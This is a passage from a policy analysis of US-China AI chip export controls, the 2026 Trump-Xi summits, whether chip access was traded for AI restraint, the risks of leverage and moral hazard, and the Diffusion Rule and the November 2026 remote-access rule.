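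The administration's first argument for selling the chips is that they are generations behind the best, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Kessler has said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the restrictions have helped Huawei and could push other countries towards Chinese technology. Officials in Washington seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

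These arguments conflict. A chip too old to help China much is unlikely to persuade Chinese companies to stop buying from Huawei, while one good enough to keep them buying from Nvidia will also help them train better models. The H200 might fall in between, but Beijing has limited purchases, so nobody has been able to find out. Refusing to sell also has a drawback, because the longer China goes without American chips, the more reason it has to make its own.

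Both camps argue about which policy would better preserve the American lead, and neither treats chips as something to trade for restraint. An official who thinks that way has no obvious reason to ask China for longer safety tests in return for a licence. When Washington used chip controls as leverage, it asked for rare earths and a share of the revenue.

Beijing has regarded the controls since 2022 as an attack on China's technological and economic rise. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese officials would treat any new control as a violation of the Busan truce and retaliate with controls on rare earths. He was thinking particularly of the Match Act, a bill that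 would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more of the chip-making equipment they sell to China.

China may therefore care more about stopping the next control than about getting the next chip. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) likewise judged that Beijing aimed to forestall new tariffs and export controls at the May summit. Washington would give up less by promising not to tighten controls further than by shipping its best chips, and it could easily withdraw the promise after a breach. But China is already trading minerals for something like that promise, and it has good reason to doubt that Washington would keep it.

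### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, was about trade. China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, and to address shortages of rare earths and other minerals. The two leaders also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) mentions neither AI nor chips.

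After the May summit, Beijing announced that the two governments would discuss matching tariff cuts on at least $30 billion of goods, while the American statements did not address tariffs, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Each government tends to leave out its own concessions, so an outsider looking for a hidden exchange has to read both sets of announcements.

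The two countries added AI to their agenda in September, when Xi visited Washington. A few days earlier, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had discussed AI safety in New York. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who attended, said nobody raised export controls. He also said the United States had excluded all export controls "that are national security issues" from that week's trade talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found China's silence on the controls strange, since Xi had regularly raised them with President Biden. Chan thinks China has become more confident that it can make its own chips.

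The summit produced the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not require either government to prevent accidents.

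On trade, the two governments agreed to recommend better tariff treatment for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and the leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that China wanted to stop American progress and that he did not want to open up American AI because the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

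Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to use the AI dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also discussed tariff cuts, farm purchases and investment in the speech, but as separate matters. If China adopted a better test because an American official had described it, it would be exercising restraint without an inducement.

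CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. By 20 November the White House had not published its own account. That day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The understanding Bessent described on human control of military operations is similarly vague.

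Trump also said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, although China would then make its own. He had told Fox News that week that Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Sales would therefore depend on Nvidia having a better chip, regardless of what China had done about safety.

Days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. On 24 November, however, the ministry extended the minerals suspension to 27 January 2027. Letting it expire on 27 November would have been the simplest countermeasure. Shortly after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines ordered 50 Boeing aircraft.

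The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several reasons for this patience. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Beijing also trusts Trump more than the officials around him, and it was waiting to see how strictly they would enforce the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the AI dispute from affecting the trade truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch". China could still escalate, but its first threat had failed to stop the new rule, and carrying out that threat would have risked its own tariff relief.

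### Whether any concession depended on AI restraint

Set side by side, the main exchanges look like this.

| Date | What the United States gave | What it received | AI conduct required of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Access to design software and the H20 | More rare-earth exports | None |
| August 2025 | H20 licences | 15% of the proceeds | None |
| November 2025 | Lower tariffs, delay of the subsidiaries rule | Minerals, farm purchases, fentanyl controls | None |
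| January 2026 | H200 licences | 25% of the revenue | None, though buyers must avoid military use |
| September 2026 | Planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods | Matching cuts, coal purchases | None |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | The same from China | Talks and reports of incidents |

The two governments know how to tie an economic benefit to conduct. The United States had imposed one set of tariffs because of fentanyl, and at Busan it lowered them by 10 percentage points as China promised to control the chemicals used to make it. Like AI developers, the companies that ship these chemicals are mostly outside the government's direct control. By September 2026 China had added controls on two more chemicals. Trump says that fentanyl reaching the United States by sea has fallen by 97%, although he has an interest in claiming success. A similar clause on AI would have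 been easy to write but harder to check, because training runs do not cross a border as chemical shipments do.

The two governments may have agreed to an exchange without publishing it. Greer's statement that export controls were not being negotiated does not rule this out, because American officials said in 2025 that the H20 was not part of the trade talks, and Bessent later admitted that it was. Triolo thinks neither side would acknowledge progress on chips, because people at home would see it as a concession.

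The events of November, however, make a secret deal to trade chips for AI safety unlikely. Washington restricted China's access to chips in the same week that Trump and Xi promised to cooperate on AI, whereas such a deal would probably have eased that access. China complained that the new rule broke the leaders' understandings, but it did not withdraw from the AI talks. Trump had also said in September that he would not slow American development, and Beijing would have little reason to accept limits that did not apply to the United States.

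Tariff cuts could in principle be offered in exchange for slowing AI development, but they look too small to persuade a government that believes AI will decide its place in the world. The governments have not finalised the cuts, so their value is unknown. If they averaged ten percentage points on $30 billion of goods, they would save importers $3 billion a year, less than Nvidia alone expected to lose from the H20 restriction.

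The truce may still have helped the AI talks indirectly. Trump and Xi met three times within seven months, largely to manage trade, and an AI dialogue seems unlikely to have started in the middle of the 2025 tariff war. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the Chinese economist Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing seems willing to manage the risks jointly for now without conceding that advantage.

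The talks in Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026 give some support to Thorbecke's advice to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest. Progress stalled in Geneva when China linked safety to chips. In New York, where nobody mentioned chips, the two sides agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. But China had also become less worried about the controls by 2026. And Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima only six months after Geneva, while Xi was still objecting to the controls. Separating the issues may make it easier to start talking, but it leaves the United States with nothing to offer if the talks turn to burdensome limits.

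Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The tariff truce and the pause on new rare-earth controls expire on 10 January 2027 and the minerals suspension on 27 January, so both leaders have urgent trade business to settle there. Trump will have less power to make promises from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely, because Chinese officials see the Americans fighting among themselves and "don't really know who they can talk to".

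## How leverage can increase the incentive to race

None of the exchanges between Washington and Beijing required China to develop AI more slowly, and the chip controls may have given it reasons to go faster. A state that cannot buy chips may learn to make them, and if it expects the ban to last, it may act before it falls too far behind. A state that expects a payment for stopping has a reason to build more before it stops. In each case leverage can speed up the race, whereas the over-regulation in Han and colleagues' model slowed useful development.

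### How a ban creates its own substitute

Suppose Chinese companies gain 100 a year from using American chips and would gain only 20 from Chinese ones. Access to American chips is worth 80 to them, and that is the most Washington can threaten to take away or offer to provide. If Washington bans sales of the chips to China, Nvidia's former customers have to buy from Chinese makers, who can spend the money on factories and engineers. The customers also rewrite their software for the new chips. If Chinese chips are eventually worth 70 a year, access to American ones is worth only 30, and Washington has lost more than half its leverage. Lifting the ban will not restore it, because the factories and the software already exist.

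Developers can also substitute better methods for chips. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, the slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. It reportedly used only a few thousand of them and made up for their slower connections with more efficient software, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). DeepSeek had learned to do more with fewer American chips, but it still depended on them.

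### What the Chinese chip market shows

China's chip market has moved in the direction this argument predicts. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. It expects Chinese chip suppliers' share to rise from 46% to 56%, and the share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to rise from 20% to 23%. SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025) reports that TrendForce put the foreign share at about 63% in 2024.

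The decline in the foreign share is more certain than its exact level. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) cites data from another research firm, IDC, that put Chinese makers' share at nearly 41% in 2025, which implies a foreign share of about 59%. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026, up from the roughly 50% it had forecast eight months earlier. Chinese chips cannot have improved that much in eight months, so much of the revision probably reflects H200s that never arrived.

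Chinese chipmakers' share of their domestic market can also rise while the total supply of chips shrinks. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites 2025 shipments of about 4 million AI chips, of which about 1.64 million were Chinese. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese AI chips grew at that rate, they would reach about 3 million. If those made up 90% of the market, the total would be about 3.3 million chips, 17% fewer than in 2025. Chinese companies would depend less on Nvidia but have fewer new chips.

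Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than they got. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000) by the end of October 2026, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Yet Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He linked this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

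Chinese companies have also rushed to buy the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker workstation chip that complies with the American controls. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts total Chinese orders at more than six million. One person familiar with the matter said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Stockton reports in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* that about 700,000 should arrive by the end of 2027. Buyers who expect rationing may order more than they need, so the six million probably overstates demand. Still, companies would have little reason to order the chip if they had a Chinese one that was just as good.

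Chinese demand for American chips extends to data centres abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres with Chinese customers might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects other buyers to take those chips, but the forecast roughly indicates how much compute Chinese companies want to rent.

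Chinese chips are still far from fully replacing American ones. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li 2026) reports that American chips still lead in training the most advanced models. Huawei has relied on a limited stock of older Samsung memory, and China's main memory maker was only preparing to produce a newer type in late 2026. Trump claims that the United States leads China in AI by at least a year. Access to American chips is still worth a lot to Chinese companies, but a deal on restraint needs the agreement of their government, which is already turning the chips away.

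### Would China have done this anyway?

Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 controls. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published a year later, aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's core components and basic materials by 2025. Huawei announced its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2018. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), which traces the research behind Chinese patents from 2000 to 2025, finds that the patents have come to draw much more on Chinese science. The 2022 controls may have accelerated that change, but they can't explain the whole 25-year trend.

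To measure how much the controls added to Chinese patenting, a researcher needs to compare restricted goods with goods that Beijing also wanted to make at home but Washington did not restrict. Suppose Chinese patents rose by 60% for restricted chips and by 40% for similar unrestricted ones. If both had been rising at the same rate beforehand, the controls would account for about 20 percentage points of the rise for restricted chips. That estimate could be too high if Chinese engineers had moved from working on unrestricted chips to working on restricted ones.

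Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come close to this comparison. They studied an earlier set of American export controls, comparing the restricted products with others that officials had proposed to restrict but then exempted. Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of those goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted fields.

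Studies of companies on the US export blacklist are less consistent. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found that blacklisting did not increase companies' research spending between 2015 and 2022. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang) used data from 2010 to 2017 and found that blacklisting hurt innovation at first but led companies to do more research later. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after a company was listed, partly because of government subsidies. Some of the disagreement could be because a blacklisted company loses suppliers and customers, so it may have less to invest even while its Chinese competitors and suppliers gain.

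Subsidies also make it harder to isolate the effect of the controls. Adjusting for subsidies removes part of that effect if Beijing paid them because of the controls, but not adjusting overstates it if Beijing would have paid them anyway. Dated budget decisions would help show which is the case, especially if spending on restricted chips rose soon after October 2022 and exceeded earlier plans.

Relaxing the controls provides another test. In January 2026, after Washington opened the way for H200 sales, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2026) forecast that Chinese cloud companies would buy the chip in quantity. Beijing held back most of the purchases. By then, Chinese policy was keeping out foreign chips that Washington allowed to be sold. The sales figures are consistent with both a long-standing plan for self-reliance and a decision, prompted by the controls,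 not to depend on Washington. Internal Chinese documents might distinguish the two.

China's own leverage has produced the same reaction. In 2010 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, and some prices rose by as much as 4,500%, according to NDTV. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that the industries most exposed to the restrictions increased their rare-earth innovation and their exports compared with less exposed ones. In the paper's model, these adjustments made up for the economic loss. Yet China still produces over 90% of the world's rare earths, and 15 years after the restrictions it could use them to win concessions from Washington. A sender can therefore sometimes use its leverage several times before substitutes replace what it supplies.

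### Copeland's theory of expected trade

A state that cannot find a substitute in time may turn to force. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders choose between peace and conflict based largely on the trade they expect in future, and less on how much they have now. When a dependent state expects trade to continue, he thinks liberals are right that trade discourages war, because war would interrupt it. But when the state expects to be cut off, he thinks realists are right that dependence makes it insecure and tempts it to seize what it needs.

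Suppose a state gains 10 if trade continues but loses 20 if trade is cut off, because its industry has come to rely on imports. If its leaders see a 90% chance that trade will continue, the expected value of trade is 7 (90% of 10, minus 10% of 20). If they see a 50% chance, it is −5. If they value war at −3, they keep the peace in the first case and fight in the second, even though current trade is the same in both.

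An inducement such as a shipment of chips may do little to reassure a state that expects it to be the last, but a state that gets nothing today may still hold back from racing if it believes that trade will resume.

### The 1941 oil embargo

Copeland devotes much of his book to Japan, which in 1941 bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, and President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Within weeks, Japan could no longer buy American oil. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that existing stocks would last two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. Each month of delay would therefore leave the navy weaker.

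In November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina if Washington restored trade, supplied oil and stopped obstructing Japanese efforts to settle the war in China. Washington instead demanded that Japan leave both Indochina and China. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and advanced towards the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

The timing fits Copeland's theory well. The November offer also suggests that some leaders would have postponed the war if they had expected the oil to return. But present and expected trade had collapsed at the same time, so the embargo alone cannot show which mattered more.

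Historians also object that Japan's expansion caused the embargo. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. On 2 July 1941, before the freeze, its leaders resolved to move south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) shows that many army officers had concluded from the First World War that Japan needed to control its own resources. Officers who wanted an empire so that Japan would never depend on trade were unlikely to accept better trade terms instead. Copeland can answer that they wanted the empire because they expected others to cut Japan off, but then his theory explains their ambition better than it explains the embargo's added effect.

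Historians also disagree about what Roosevelt intended. Irvine Anderson argued in *The 1941 De Facto Embargo on Oil to Japan* (1975) that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, and that officials turned the freeze into a complete ban by refusing to release the funds to pay for it. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), sees the pressure as more strategic, with Roosevelt trying to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson is right, Japan's leaders went to war over a harsher policy than the president had chosen.

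Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) adds that many of those leaders doubted they could win, but none would take responsibility for backing down. The embargo gave them a deadline, so it probably explains why they went to war when they did, in December 1941, much better than why they were willing to fight at all.

### A state that expects permanent denial of compute

Like Japan with oil, China gets much of an essential input from its main rival and has reason to expect the supply to shrink. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted by NDTV, says Democrats are signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress meets in January 2027. On Copeland's theory, the most important factor is whether Beijing thinks the denial will be permanent. A ban that Washington says it will never lift is more dangerous in this respect than an equally strict ban with terms for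 ending it.

But Japan's oil stocks were shrinking, while China's chip production is growing. A state that expects to be stronger in five years has a reason to wait. China also could not easily seize what it lacks. Japan could pump oil from captured fields, but TSMC's factories in Taiwan depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and would probably stop working after an invasion. An attack might deprive the United States of chips without giving China any, and it would risk war between two states with nuclear weapons.

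A state in this position is more likely to race than to invade. It might buy every chip it can find, put civilian computing to military use, release models after less testing, or try to slow its rival by sabotage. Even if its own chip production is growing, it has little reason to wait if it believes that the first country to build superintelligence will win permanently, because those chips might arrive too late. A sender therefore makes its chip ban more provocative by saying publicly that the race will soon be over.

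China did not appear to be rushing to catch up in 2026. It left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to protect its own chip makers, which a government that thought it had one last chance to catch up would be unlikely to do. It also extended its minerals suspension days after Washington tightened the rules on overseas data centres. Beijing seems to expect a long competition in which it can accept some delay, although stricter controls or a sudden American advance could change its mind.

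### Paying for reductions from a peak

Payments can also speed up a race by creating moral hazard, an incentive to escalate in order to be paid to stop. Suppose a state runs 100,000 AI chips, and a sender offers it $10,000 for each chip it switches off, measured from its highest total in the past two years. The state adds 40,000 chips for a few months at a net cost of $4,000 each, or $160 million. It then switches them off and collects $400 million. The state gains $240 million, and the sender has paid only to bring it back to its original 100,000 chips.

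The sender can avoid this by measuring reductions from 100,000 chips, the number in use before anyone mentioned a payment. The state then earns nothing by expanding to 140,000 and returning to 100,000. To collect $400 million, it would have to cut to 60,000.

Carbon markets have produced the same behaviour. Some chemical plants could earn credits for destroying waste gases, and the credits could be worth far more than the destruction cost. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that Russian plants generated waste gas at unprecedented levels once more waste could earn them more credits. UN rules for similar plants in developing countries limited credits based on production between 2000 and 2004. This removed the reward for exceeding the old peak, though a plant that had been producing less could still gain by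 returning to it.

The evidence that states behave this way is weaker. Critics have often accused North Korea of creating nuclear crises to get paid, but it kept its enrichment programme secret, and other states could not pay it to stop a programme they didn't know about. Trade policy provides a closer parallel. In autumn 2025 the United States and China each introduced new export controls, then suspended them at Busan as part of a wider deal. The suspensions were concessions compared with the October peak, but neither side gave up anything it had in August. Both may have had other reasons for the new controls, but they learned from the outcome that new restrictions can be exchanged for something.

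The temptation could be greater with AI because the extra chips earn money while the state waits to be paid. If each chip brought in $4,000 after other costs, the build-up in the example would cost nothing. A lower payment per chip would reduce the temptation but also buy less real restraint.

An early baseline can make a deal too expensive. If the state would have grown from 100,000 chips to 225,000 within two years anyway, promising to stay at 100,000 means giving up 125,000 chips, and the state may demand far more than the sender will pay. The parties could instead agree on a baseline that rises by, say, 20% a year, whatever the state builds. The sender would get less restraint, but a deal would be more likely. If the parties later reset the baseline to match actual use, the state again has a reason to build more before each reset.

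The sender also needs reliable figures from before the negotiations. Without a chip registry, a state could claim it had 140,000 chips all along. Customs records, electricity use and old satellite images would help check the claim. Other states may expect similar offers and start building before anyone fixes their baselines, so a sender that plans several deals should use the same past date for every baseline.

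### Signs that leverage is failing

The price of smuggled chips is a better measure of substitution than market share, because a ban raises the share of domestic chips even if buyers still prefer American ones. If Chinese companies stopped paying a large premium for restricted chips while they were still building data centres, they would probably have found a good substitute. In October 2026 the premium was still rising. Evidence of substitution would be even stronger if a leading Chinese developer could buy American chips but chose to train its best model on Chinese ones.

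Governments can lose interest in a good before companies do. Chinese officials pressed for an end to the chip controls at the 2024 AI safety talks but not at those in September 2026. A target government that stops asking for a good may still want it and be hiding its interest to get a better deal. But if it also blocks imports of the good, as Beijing has done with most H200s, offering more of it is unlikely to induce restraint.

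Signs that a target is rushing to act before it loses the chance include stockpiles larger than its data centres can use, shorter testing before releases and sudden purchases ahead of a known deadline. The orders for six million RTX PRO 5500s could be an example, but a country short of compute would place large orders anyway. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation for retaliation that spreads from trade to cyberattacks or military threats.

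To detect moral hazard, the sender should watch what the target builds between the first hint of a payment and the date when the baseline is set. A new data centre that draws little electricity would be suspicious, because chips installed only to be switched off later need not run much. But it might also be waiting for customers or a grid connection.

A sender should record these measures before it makes an offer or imposes a ban, and decide in advance which results would make it change course. Otherwise officials can interpret almost any result as success. Few orders for the H200 could mean that China cannot get the chips it needs, that it no longer needs them, or that Beijing is stopping its companies from buying them. Each explanation would call for a different American policy.

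## Conditions on countries that host or buy AI computing power

A ban on American chips harms China less as its own chip industry grows. Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have no comparable industry, and their largest AI data centres run on chips whose export the United States can approve or block. The United States should therefore have more leverage over them than over China. Since 2023 it has used that leverage mainly to keep chips and computing time away from Chinese companies.

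### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its most ambitious set of conditions, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Diffusion Rule, as it is usually called, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country's group.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
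|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Unlimited |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | A national cap worth about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027 |
| Arms-embargoed countries | 23 countries, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Applications presumed refused |

The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the Commerce Department's measure of a chip's computing power, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Washington could raise the cap by up to 100% for a country in the middle group whose government gave satisfactory security commitments. A company could also apply to become a "validated end user" with its own allowance. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that one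 company's allowance could be more than six times its whole country's cap.

To qualify, a company had to show that it could protect its site, computers and staff and comply with American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security also asked companies to respect human rights and have no ties to certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed advised applicants to reconsider their business with arms-embargoed countries. To build freely abroad, American cloud companies had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

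These terms covered the security of chips and models and, to some extent, a company's allegiance. They did not set a standard for how carefully AI systems should be tested.

The larger cap was hardly a reward for Malaysia when measured from Baldwin's baseline, because Malaysian companies had needed no licence before. Washington was imposing a limit and then offering to relax it. The UAE had needed licences since 2023 and had more to gain from a guaranteed allowance. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also found a gap in the incentives, since a government could bargain for a higher cap but the rule described no way for it to join the group of close allies, however much it did.

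Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. India and Israel had complained about their place in the middle group, and American companies wanted to sell abroad. The announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the Gulf, where American companies were promising large data centres.

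The Commerce Department did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026. Because the caps never took effect, nobody knows which governments would have accepted the security terms to get more chips. But the episode gave governments a reason to be slow to accept similar terms in future, since a company that had dropped its Chinese customers in early 2025 to qualify for a larger allowance would have lost that business without gaining anything.

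### How computing power reached China through third countries

Chinese companies could apparently rent abroad the advanced American chips they could not legally buy. An October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included chips that a foreign owner rented to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest.

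*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects China to rent a quarter of its AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. ChinaTalk put the share at two-fifths. Both estimates are far larger than what China has gained from the licensed H200s.

Smuggling is a different problem, because the chips themselves end up in China or with a buyer that Washington has not approved. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg estimate in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. The Commerce Department added it and six related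 companies to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026. One of the six belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which says its subsidiary never diverted any chips (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

The listing may have little effect. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, says in Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) that the department left out the provision that would have stopped Megaspeed from buying foreign-made chips. If he is right, the new licences for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand will hold back Megaspeed's suppliers more than the blacklist will.

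A Carnegie Endowment article predicted in May 2025 that controls on a few countries would move smuggling elsewhere. The United States had restricted exports to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The article named India, other parts of Asia and Latin America as likely next locations. Eighteen months later, the Commerce Department listed Brazil as a country with a high risk of diversion, which shows that officials suspected smuggling there but does not prove that smugglers had moved there.

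### What the November rule requires

The Commerce Department released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and ordered it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this announcement as a sign that the government was divided. A foreign government that wants to negotiate an exception may therefore not know which department to approach.

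**Licences for five countries.** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. US Commerce Department officials decide case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with the department on enforcement. The licence is therefore partly an inducement to the host government, whose companies may get more chips if it polices them better. The department can add other countries later.

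The UAE also faces a licence requirement, but on easier terms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that officials will presume approval for other transactions.

In the five countries, no licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must report each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption benefits the US government because it can punish an American owner in an American court. The host country still gets construction work and electricity sales, but it has less say over who uses the computers.

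**Data centres that serve restricted companies.** Exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt from this part of the rule. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips are not exported.

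The threshold of 758 H100s is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import each year without a licence. That many chips draw less than a tenth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre, so enforcement depends on customer records.

An exporter must find out whom a data centre serves and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. The restrictions also cover a customer in a permitted country if it is training models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

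The department adds up the capacity of data centres that share computing tasks, so operators cannot escape the limit by dividing work between them. But ten unconnected sites could apparently each provide 700 H100s, or 7,000 in total, without a licence. Chinese companies would struggle to train one large model on these chips, but could use them to run finished models for customers. The rule also exempts computing that only ranks or recommends products and content, if the exporter reports it.

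The department now says that the 2023 rule always prohibited shipments to a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the capacity, even remotely, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Its legal position is uncertain because Congress did not pass a bill, which the department had supported, to give it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale questions whether existing law allows everything in the new rule. A court could therefore strike down a condition after hosts have reorganised their business around it.

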